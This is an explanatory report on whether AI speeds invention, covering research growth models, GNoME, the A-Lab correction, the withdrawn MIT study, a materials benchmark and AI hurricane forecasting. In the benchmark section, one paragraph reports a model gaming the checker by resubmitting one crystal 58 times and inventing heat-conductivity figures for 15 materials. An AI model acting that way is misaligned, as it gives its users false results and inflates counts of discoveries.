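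The economist Benjamin Jones applies the idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory can partly make up for a scarce input by using more of a cheap one, whereas the simple formula treats the mix of work as fixed. In his main example, the maximum speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that AI leaves unimproved, while in the simple formula it is 1 divided by the share itself.

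Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely good but human labour, the other two-thirds, did not improve, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over half of the human tasks, research could be up to nine times as fast, and if it took over 90%, up to 225 times. Benjamin Jones expects fields such as pure mathematics to come closer to these speeds than drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work.

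*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks across the whole economy. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding it back.

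*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that automation could happen much sooner. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and co-authors have built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will be able to do the hardest tasks. Past data is a weak guide to that because no earlier machine could do nearly all intellectual work.

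Checking AI's work might be one of the last human tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification would limit growth even if AI did 99% of the work. By a simple calculation, however, leaving 1% of the work to humans would still allow the whole to be done up to 100 times faster.

Binder makes a similar point about production. If people must still do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before there is a shortage of workers, because people replaced by machines elsewhere can move to that task. He expects someone to have automated it by then. This is a good reply when the remaining task needs more workers, but not when extra workers can't speed it up, as with a two-year durability test.

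### How hard is the technology?

A grid operator can't use general models of research to estimate how long a particular battery would take to develop. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho see the same problem across the whole debate. Predictions that AI will soon build nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft depend on the claims that AI will become extremely capable and that enough capable AI workers could develop these things in a few years. Denain and Ho find the first claim quite plausible and think researchers have studied it seriously. They think almost nobody has studied the second, even though some technologies are clearly much harder to develop than others.

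One proposed method is to choose a technology, define it precisely, state assumptions about AI, and then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. For multi-day storage, the definition might be a 100-hour battery at $20 per kilowatt-hour. The assumptions would cover the number of AI workers, their speed and the laboratory equipment they control. Changing one assumption at a time would show whether developing the battery requires more thinking, more equipment or just more time.

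This builds on exploratory engineering, which means using known science to work out a detailed design for something that nobody can build yet. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. The calculation relies on this equation:

starting mass / final mass = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed)

A rocket must gain roughly 9 kilometres per second to reach orbit. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to start out about 7.4 (e²) times as heavy as it ends up. With exhaust at 1.5 kilometres per second, a high estimate for gunpowder, it has to start out about 400 times as heavy. Engineers can therefore rule out gunpowder and keep liquid fuel as an option without building either rocket.

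Denain and Ho dispute the claim that others have already done this work, because most studies estimate economic growth, which may reveal little about when a specific technology will arrive. They answer the objection that the future is too uncertain by pointing to Tsiolkovsky and to Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. They admit that they chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

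The last objection is that people can't model an AI far smarter than themselves. Denain and Ho reply that people don't always have to, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the failure would at least show what the smarter ones would have to do differently.

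The historical examples support using exploratory engineering to find out what is possible. They give weaker support for using it to estimate dates, which planners need. Tsiolkovsky's equation was correct in 1903, but no one could have used it to predict that a rocket would reach space in 1944.

### A power system that copies itself

Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of the analysis they want, Binder's work on solar power. Binder asks how quickly an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its energy supply. The key quantity is the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. Today's large solar installations take about a year.

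Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last for decades, but Binder designs one to last one year. It is a thin plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. It uses two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, to capture different colours of light. The whole system, including iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

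If energy were the only constraint, such a system could double in size every week or so, because new panels help to make more panels. Building the factories also takes energy, which raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and processing and construction time raise it to 16. Delays in moving materials between factories would add more, but across four versions of the design the minimum stays between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of delay at every link.

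These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Robots do all the work, and the main calculation puts the factories next to each other.
- Engineers have had the equivalent of decades to improve the technology. Nobody yet makes these perovskite cells at large scale.
- A catalyst in the batteries lasts a year, although researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from about 55% to 50%.
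- Other industries can keep up. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but is less sure about robots and computer chips.
- Minerals remain available. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, roughly five times the 18 terawatts at the low end of his estimates, though seawater could supply iodine and a different design might avoid caesium.

The result is therefore a limit on how fast energy production could grow, and Binder doesn't predict that it will grow that fast. It still makes a general appeal to "physical limits" much less convincing as an argument against rapid deployment. It is less informative about invention, because it assumes the engineering is already done. A year-long outdoor test of the film would last more than twenty of the 16-day doubling periods.

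Binder estimates slower growth with existing technology. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output about once a year. Electricity generation would take about four years to double if we started from today's economy, which has few robots.

### Could AI spread slowly, or even slow science down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that many still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Their example, quoted in AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false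 alarms.

Binder replies that advanced AI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new machine, because it could learn how an organisation already does things. He notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. He expects regulation to slow the adoption of robots, but thinks some country would allow them because it would become much richer by doing so. He considers a few years of delay insignificant compared with the uncertainty over whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

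The comparison with workers is persuasive for office work and software, but weaker in hospitals, where even an excellent foreign surgeon needs a licence. A delay of a few years also matters to a utility that needs storage by a particular winter, even if it may be negligible in the history of technology.

In the 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They suspect that the growth in papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so they keep citing famous work and overlook unusual ideas. Universities reward long publication lists, which encourages safe projects. Using AI to write more papers would then increase output without removing what slows progress.

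Errors in AI-based research could also slow invention. Mistakes in using machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. An AI model that predicts well might also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths, and predicted their positions very well even though the theory was wrong.

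Scientists who use AI publish more papers, receive more citations and are promoted sooner, but their research covers a narrower range of questions, according to *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause.

The best reply is that this evidence concerns human scientists using AI as a tool. Advanced AI could read every paper, rerun the code and look for neglected ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI could help find errors. A company developing a battery also has less reason to care about publication counts, because customers will notice if the battery doesn't work. But a bottleneck could still slow laboratory work. If an AI proposes a million new electrodes, someone has to decide which few hundred to make and test.

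## Has AI supplied new materials?

AI has proposed far more new crystals than chemists could ever try to make, because a computer can propose one in seconds, while a chemist may need weeks to find out whether it can be made. Most of these crystals exist only as database entries. Chemists have tried to make a few of them, but have often produced a different material instead.

### From a predicted crystal to a useful material

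A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. To predict one, a program lists the elements and gives each atom a position. There are five steps from there to a useful material:

1. **Calculated stability:** researchers calculate that the atoms would stay in this arrangement and not turn into something else.
2. **Synthesis:** someone makes a sample.
3. **Confirmed structure:** measurements show that the sample really is the predicted crystal.
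4. **Useful properties:** the sample does something well, such as conducting lithium or absorbing sunlight.
5. **Affordable manufacture:** a factory can make enough of it at a price that buyers will pay.

A material becomes an invention when someone has made it and shown that it is useful. Affordable manufacture is part of deployment.

To calculate stability, researchers usually use density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the energy of a group of atoms using quantum mechanics. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has less energy. For example, if a compound has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom and the best competing mixture has −0.98, the compound is stable by 20 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. But *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) reports that DFT is typically wrong by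 tens of meV, about as much as the margin for most compounds, and that chemists have made many compounds that should be unstable by this test.

Heat causes another problem. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give every atom its own place, but in a hot furnace similar atoms tend to swap places. There are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, which gives disorder an advantage. If two elements mix randomly in equal numbers, the advantage is

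energy per mixed atom = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (0.086 meV per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000 kelvin this comes to about 60 meV. If the ordered arrangement isn't better by at least that much, the elements will probably mix, and the result may be a compound that chemists already know.

Chemists usually check the structure with X-ray diffraction. They shine X-rays at a powder and record how strongly the rays scatter at each angle, which gives a series of peaks. An ordered crystal often produces a few peaks that a disordered one lacks. If the elements have similar numbers of electrons, though, those peaks may be too faint to see.

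### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Programs generated candidates, mostly by changing some of the elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated which would be stable. The researchers checked the most promising ones with density functional theory (DFT) calculations, trained the network on the results and repeated the process. Over six rounds, the share of the network's picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

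The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with everything already in the databases, but only 381,000 were still stable when the researchers also compared them with each other. That is about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals known before. The new crystals include 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough to use in batteries.

Nearly all of these crystals had completed only the first step. The best evidence that the predictions could be right was that other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals. That is about one in 500, but it is a poor measure of GNoME's accuracy because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

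In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" that any of the crystals were at once new, believable and useful. They picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known type of structure. One entry put hafnium and zirconium in separate places, but the two metals are so similar that they would almost certainly mix, which would make the material essentially a known compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen.

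Ten is a small sample, but if only three-quarters of the database had matched known structures, the chance of all ten matching would have been about 6%. The whole database also showed signs of false order. Its four most common symmetry types, covering about 34% of entries, all lacked a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for 1%. About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which rules out most practical uses.

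Google DeepMind told 404 Media, in *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all its claims and had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. That is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since a familiar structure can still give a useful material when a new element greatly changes the crystal's properties. It doesn't answer the objection about disorder, because a crystal whose atoms don't stay in the predicted places isn't the one GNoME predicted.

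Cheetham and Seshadri thought the overall method was sound and expected some of the entries to be strikingly new. They objected partly because nobody has time to look through them all. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that chemists already know about 50,000 inorganic crystals and have measured the properties of only a fraction of them.

Chemical & Engineering News reported in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* that by December 2025 some critics wanted the journal to retract the paper because they believed many of the crystals were duplicates.

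### The A-Lab

On the same day in 2023, a team at Berkeley reported that robots had begun making predicted crystals. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

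For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and took an X-ray pattern, which other models interpreted. If less than half of the sample was the target, an algorithm used the failed attempt to choose different ingredients. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day.

By learning from failures, the algorithm did improve the yield of nine targets, including six that the published recipes had failed to produce. One of the nine was a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. Its ingredients first formed two other compounds that had little tendency to react further, because the remaining reaction would have released only 8 meV per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

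The trouble began when chemists looked at the X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had not made a single new material. Of the 36 products that the Berkeley team had classed as full successes, they found that:

- 24 showed no evidence of the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version
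- 18 had X-ray patterns that fitted the claimed structure very badly
- 3 were correctly identified but already in the standard database of known crystals.

Some products had more than one of these problems. For example, the A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ should have had magnesium and nickel in separate positions in the crystal, which would have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in a single crystal, which chemists had studied for years. Five other products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

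Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, conceded within days that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (VentureBeat, *AI meets materials science*). The formal correction took more than two years. In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the software, not necessarily to science, and the original paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

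The corrected score is 36 out of 57, or 63%. It counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so it doesn't contradict the finding that many products were known disordered compounds. The two sides still disagree about how well some products match their X-ray patterns, but the Berkeley team no longer claims to have discovered 41 materials. Widdowson and Kurlin later took a few seconds to find close matches among known crystals for all 43 products, including partial successes (*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space*, 2025). The Berkeley team could have run a similar check before announcing its results.

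The robots' work is still impressive. They carried out synthesis, the second step, faster than most human teams could, and the software was usually right about the sample's main ingredient. Confirming the structure was the weak point. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that the Berkeley group has since changed its software to send ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert. This makes the results more reliable, but the process again depends on a person.

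In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the 17 targets that the laboratory failed to make to slow reactions. Researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of those samples by hand and heating them further. The robots could not do this at the time, although it is standard practice and presumably not hard to automate.

### The study that MIT disowned

Neither GNoME nor the A-Lab provided evidence that AI leads to useful products. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to have found such evidence. He described an American company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials researchers. Those using it supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more new products, according to The Decoder, in *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity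 study used data that cannot be trusted*. The most productive tenth of scientists supposedly increased their output by 81%.

The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the paper (Futurism, *More than just embarrassing*). In May 2025 MIT announced that it had confidentially reviewed the paper and wanted it withdrawn from public discussion (*Assuring an accurate research record*). MIT had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" (Stanford, *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*). The site that hosted the paper removed it, citing concerns about the validity of the data. To protect student privacy, MIT did not publish the details of its review.

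The 44% figure should no longer count as evidence. The true effect may not be zero, but this paper can't be used to estimate it. The paper was probably so popular because almost nobody else had followed AI's effect from the laboratory to finished products, and its withdrawal means that such research is still scarce.

Doubts about Toner-Rodgers's paper also took much longer to become public than doubts about the A-Lab. The Berkeley team had published its X-ray patterns, so chemists across the Atlantic could find mistakes within days. Toner-Rodgers's data were confidential and came from an unnamed company, so readers could not check them. A modest result with open data is therefore a better guide to whether to plan on AI materials than a spectacular result whose data are closed.

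### What chemists have made since

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent test. The University of Florida team tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, a quick and cheap method, and heated some samples for another week.

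| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicts to be stable | 6 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A crystal in which some of the elements were mixed or their order was unclear | 11 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not fully identify | 4 |

Only three of the first six were completely new compounds. Two others had appeared in older papers, and the last was a new composition with a structure already known for the same elements. So about one attempt in eleven produced a new compound as predicted.

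None of the 34 came from GNoME, and the databases contain many predictions made without AI. But those predictions rely on the same kind of DFT calculation that GNoME used, so the failures are probably relevant to its crystals too. Arc melting may have been the wrong method for some of the 34, and slower methods might do better.

The three new compounds all contain platinum, and one of them, TiPt₅Si, is about 93% platinum by weight. Platinum is so expensive that such a material would need remarkable properties to be worth making in bulk.

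Other tests have had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. Prein and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used AI to rank candidates by how easy they should be to make. They made 7 of 16 in an automated laboratory, but six of the seven had already been reported. Joseph Montoya and co-authors spent about $2.50 on electricity for each compound their AI identified. They then tried six sets of elements and found new compounds in only one, but not the ones they had predicted.

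Microsoft's researchers had a similar result with a generative AI model that produces new crystal structures directly. It proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

Better software could avoid some of these failures. An existing model uses only a compound's chemical formula to estimate how likely the compound is to be disordered. In the Florida test, it gave at least a 50% chance of disorder to nine of the ten compounds that formed a disordered version of the prediction, and no more than 20% to any of the six that formed as predicted. It would have missed some other failures, since some compounds with an estimated 1% chance of disorder separated into other substances.

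Improving a known material is easier for self-driving laboratories than finding a new one. Researchers have used them to increase the yield of carbon nanotubes and the performance of solar cells. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another system that makes thin films, measures them and uses the results to decide what to make next. Each experiment produces a number for the software to improve, and nobody has to settle whether the material is new. Improving known materials therefore seems a more promising way to get useful properties soon, though improving a solar cell is a smaller achievement than inventing a new kind.

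### The search for superconductors

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, which for most of them is extremely low. One that worked at room temperature and was easy to make into wire could save much of the power that grids now lose as heat. It would also make powerful magnets cheaper.

AI has made the search for candidate materials much faster. Pires and colleagues' database, Alexandria, contains about 145,000 calculations of how a crystal's vibrations affect its electrons, the usual basis for predicting the critical temperature of a conventional superconductor. A neural network trained on these calculations can estimate that temperature from a crystal's structure alone, with an average error of about 1.4 degrees.

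That error is measured against other calculations rather than real samples. The method also covers only superconductors in which vibrations make the electrons pair up, which does not seem to explain the copper oxides, which work at much higher temperatures than most. If the predicted crystal comes out disordered, its critical temperature may also differ from the prediction. So far the calculations have produced only a long list of candidates, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that many of the compounds that laboratories have tested from such searches were already known.

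Testing known compounds may be a better strategy than searching for new ones. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that most breakthroughs in materials, such as high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring compounds that chemists had already made. A known compound can be just as useful as a new one, and if AI finds a new use for it, chemists have already synthesized it and confirmed its structure.

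### Can AI agents work out how to make a material?

General-purpose AI can now do more of the work that comes before the laboratory. Pires and colleagues connected a commercial coding assistant, running Claude Opus 5.5, to their database and simulation tools. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic material that nobody had tried in a solar cell and that someone could make. The assistant took 4 minutes and 20 seconds to choose one and write a plan for making it.

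The AI's first choice was SrSnS₂, a compound of strontium, tin and sulfur with suitable electrical properties. It then found that the best way of making the compound would release only 6 meV per atom. Half of the atoms in SrSnS₂ are metals, so the formula above gives mixing them an advantage of about 30 meV per atom at 1,000 kelvin. The AI rejected the compound because the metals would probably mix, the problem that spoiled many earlier predictions.

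The AI chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made once, in 2011, with half of the zinc missing. The researchers later checked its electrical properties with a more detailed calculation, which roughly agreed with the AI's estimate. They did not report making a sample, so the work produced only a well-chosen candidate and a plan.

Pires and colleagues point out that confirming a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. Even choosing the ingredients is hard to automate. They searched 23.4 million pairs of ingredients for ways to make barium titanate, a common electronic material, and found 688,006 that should work in theory, but only 284 of these left nothing that would be hard to remove. When they ranked recipes for many compounds by the energy released, the ranking was worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic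 reactions tend to involve substances that are dangerous or difficult to handle.

*Material Discovery Bench* tests the same weakness on a larger scale. Discovered Materials, the company behind it, looks for new materials for the semiconductor industry, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It asks AI models to find an electrical insulator that conducts heat well. Chipmakers want one because stacking memory and processors would save a lot of energy, but the stack overheats.

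To pass, a proposed material must be new and meet several targets in simulations:

- It conducts heat at more than 20 watts per metre per kelvin.
- Its dielectric constant, which measures how strongly it responds to an electric field, is below 10.
- It is stiff enough to use in a chip.
- It is dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms return to their places after a small push.

Dynamic stability is a weaker requirement than the stability GNoME looked for. Diamond, for instance, is dynamically stable even though graphite has slightly less energy at ordinary pressure. Including such materials is therefore reasonable, but a material can be dynamically stable even if there is no obvious way to make it.

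All seven models found materials that passed, more than 500 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of four per run. The company also asked for a recipe for each material, and another AI graded the recipes using criteria that experts in thin films had written. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Worth trying but unlikely to work | Plausible |
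|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of more than 500 materials had a plausible recipe, and the company is now trying to make that material. The company's figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 add up to slightly more than the number of recipes.

Some of the rejected recipes might work, since a bad grade doesn't show that a recipe would fail in an experiment. The company says experts checked the AI grader, but the grades would be more convincing if a laboratory had also tried a sample of the rejected recipes. The models were also working without the large database of reactions that Pires and colleagues provided, which might have helped. Still, even if the grader wrongly rejected 20 good recipes, more than 95% of the materials would have no good recipe.

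Some of the models cheated as well. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing ever larger blocks of the same crystal, which the checking software counted as new materials. In another run, it made up the heat conductivity of 15 materials in a row. The company would have recalculated those figures anyway, but such cheating is a reason to be careful with any count of AI discoveries that nobody has checked independently.

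### Is anyone selling an AI-proposed material?

None of these projects has reported a commercial product. GNoME produced a database, and the Florida group made small samples in the laboratory. The A-Lab can make several grams of powder at a time, which is enough to test in a small device, but a battery for the power grid needs materials by the tonne. Only Toner-Rodgers's study claimed to connect AI-designed materials with a large number of products.

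Companies may be selling materials that AI helped to choose without saying so, particularly where the AI only adjusted an existing recipe. Manufacturers have good reasons to keep this secret. But a grid operator can't plan around a secret material, and no public result yet shows an AI-proposed crystal that has gone from calculation to affordable manufacture.

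## Has AI supplied better simulations?

AI has clearly improved weather forecasts and made them much quicker to produce. In chemistry it has made simulations faster, though not always more accurate. In medicine, simulations still replace only a few kinds of test.

Simulation matters because the main objection to rapid invention is that experiments are slow. The ten-year research programme described earlier included eight six-month rounds of experiments. If a simulation could replace the first seven rounds, and AI did the thinking a hundred times as fast, the programme would take less than seven months. But the simulation would have to be right about designs that nobody had tested. If it were wrong, the last round would fail and the researchers would start again.

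### Solving equations or learning from examples

A physical simulation of the weather divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from the measured temperature, pressure and wind in each. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate what each box will be like a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it has a forecast for next week. This requires accurate starting measurements and a supercomputer. Because the laws of physics don't change, the method can in principle handle conditions that have never occurred. Its main weakness is that it can't directly calculate anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, so modellers have to use approximate rules instead.

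A learned model predicts the weather without solving the equations. Developers train a neural network on examples of how the weather changed, until it can predict the later weather from the earlier weather. The examples can come from past records or from a slower simulation. The trained network is very fast, but it needs a great many examples and may fail on cases unlike any of them. If the examples came from a simulation, the network also tends to reproduce that simulation's errors.

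It can also be hard to tell when a learned model will fail. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry says in Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that forecasters don't know why such a model gets a particular forecast right or wrong.

### How Google's weather model works

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues) describes Google DeepMind's model, which covers the world with a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart. At each point it predicts temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 heights, plus conditions at the surface, nearly 90 million numbers in all. It takes the two most recent states of the weather and predicts the state six hours later. The model repeats this step 60 times, feeding its own predictions back in, to produce a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

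The researchers first trained the model on global weather from 1979 to early 2018, then added more recent data and records of past tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes. In the last stage, they had it predict up to eight steps in a row so that it learned to handle its own errors.

Nobody can predict the weather exactly, so the model adds random numbers to each run and produces many different forecasts. The researchers score the whole set against what happened:

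score = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is the true value, and x and x′ are two forecasts picked at random from the set. Lower scores are better. Suppose a storm's winds reach 100 knots. A model that forecast only 90 knots scores 10. One that gave equal chances to 90 and 110 scores 10 − 5 = 5, because its forecasts reflected the uncertainty. A model that forecast only 100 scores zero.

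### How much better are hurricane forecasts?

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It puts the gain at about a decade of ordinary progress.

The best independent evidence comes from the US National Hurricane Center, which grades every forecast after the season ends. The table gives average forecast errors for the Atlantic in 2025, from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and wind errors are in knots. The simple baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and records of past storms.

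| Forecast | Track, 1 day ahead | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind speed, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 14.6 |
| Center's official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 14.6 |
| European physical model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 29.6 |
| American physical model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 25.8 |
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 31.0 |

DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles. The European model's error was already that large at about 49 hours and the American model's at about 38, so at the same accuracy DeepMind gave roughly 23 hours more lead time than the European model and 34 more than the American. The official forecast reached that error at about 63 hours, so DeepMind's lead over the human forecasters was only nine hours. Those forecasters could also consult AI models during the season, so the official forecast doesn't measure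 what people can do without AI.

DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic disappeared at five days, although that result rests on only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 22% smaller than the official one. It has done even better in the 2026 season, beating the official track forecasts up to September 6 by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

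DeepMind has less of an advantage on storm strength. In 2026 its model has only kept pace with the official forecasts, and a method that blends several models and corrects their usual errors has done better. Conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros reports. But DeepMind's model forecast the storm's strength less accurately than the center's blend did.

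A cyclone's strength is hard to predict because it depends on the storm's small, fast-changing core, which a 28-kilometre grid can barely represent. Training can make the problem worse. If a storm might be in either of two places, a network penalised for its average error does best by predicting a weak storm spread over both. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found that its AI model underestimated cyclone winds in 2025 by almost 29 knots on average. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, trained a second model on the first model's errors from earlier years. On the 2025 storms, this cut the average underestimate to about 2 knots and the overall error by two-thirds. The error was still about 23 knots for storms that strengthened very quickly, which are among the most dangerous because people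 have little time to prepare.

Google avoided some of this by training its network to predict a storm's wind speed directly from cyclone records, instead of reading it off the grid. Even so, Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why such a coarse grid works so well.

Forecasters still add consistency from one forecast to the next, which average errors don't measure. Cities need that consistency because they can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track error overall, but the early ones jumped about while the official forecast shifted gradually.

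### What forecasters had already built

The network could learn this much because meteorologists had spent decades collecting and checking the data. Weather satellites have filled in gaps over oceans and remote land since the 1960s (Fortune, 2025). The main training archive contains about 57,000 snapshots of global weather at six-hour intervals. Google added records of nearly 5,000 storms, which experts had corrected after each storm.

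The archive also depended on physics. Nobody has ever measured the temperature at a million points and 13 heights at once, so the European Centre fills the gaps by combining the available observations with forecasts from its physical model. The network learned from this reconstruction, and Google's live forecasts start from a similar reconstruction of the current weather. AI has therefore taken over predicting next week's weather from today's, but a physical model still helps estimate today's weather.

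Checking forecasts against what happened also mattered. The hurricane center issues a forecast every six hours during a storm and later compares each one with the storm's actual path. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in the center's one- to three-day forecasts have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, mostly before it used any AI. When Google's model arrived, forecasters already had an agreed way to measure it and strong competitors to compare it with, so they could start to trust it within a season.

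Storm records are poorer in other parts of the world. In a report published with *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a referee asked whether a model that learned largely from well-measured Atlantic storms might wrongly apply what it learned there to the Indian Ocean. The referee also worried that the paper might make cyclone forecasting look like a solved problem and discourage further research.

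### Climate is harder

A weather forecast can be checked within days, but a climate simulation might have to describe the 2080s, when there could be more carbon dioxide in the air than at any time in the archive. People would have to decide how to respond before they could check whether the simulation was right.

Researchers can test for this weakness by withholding some past events from a model's training data. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and co-authors removed every strong tropical cyclone, Category 3 to 5, from the training data of an AI weather model. When they used it to forecast Category 5 storms, it predicted much weaker ones. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So a learned model can handle a kind of event that is new to one region if its training data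 includes similar events from another, but it struggles if the data includes none from anywhere.

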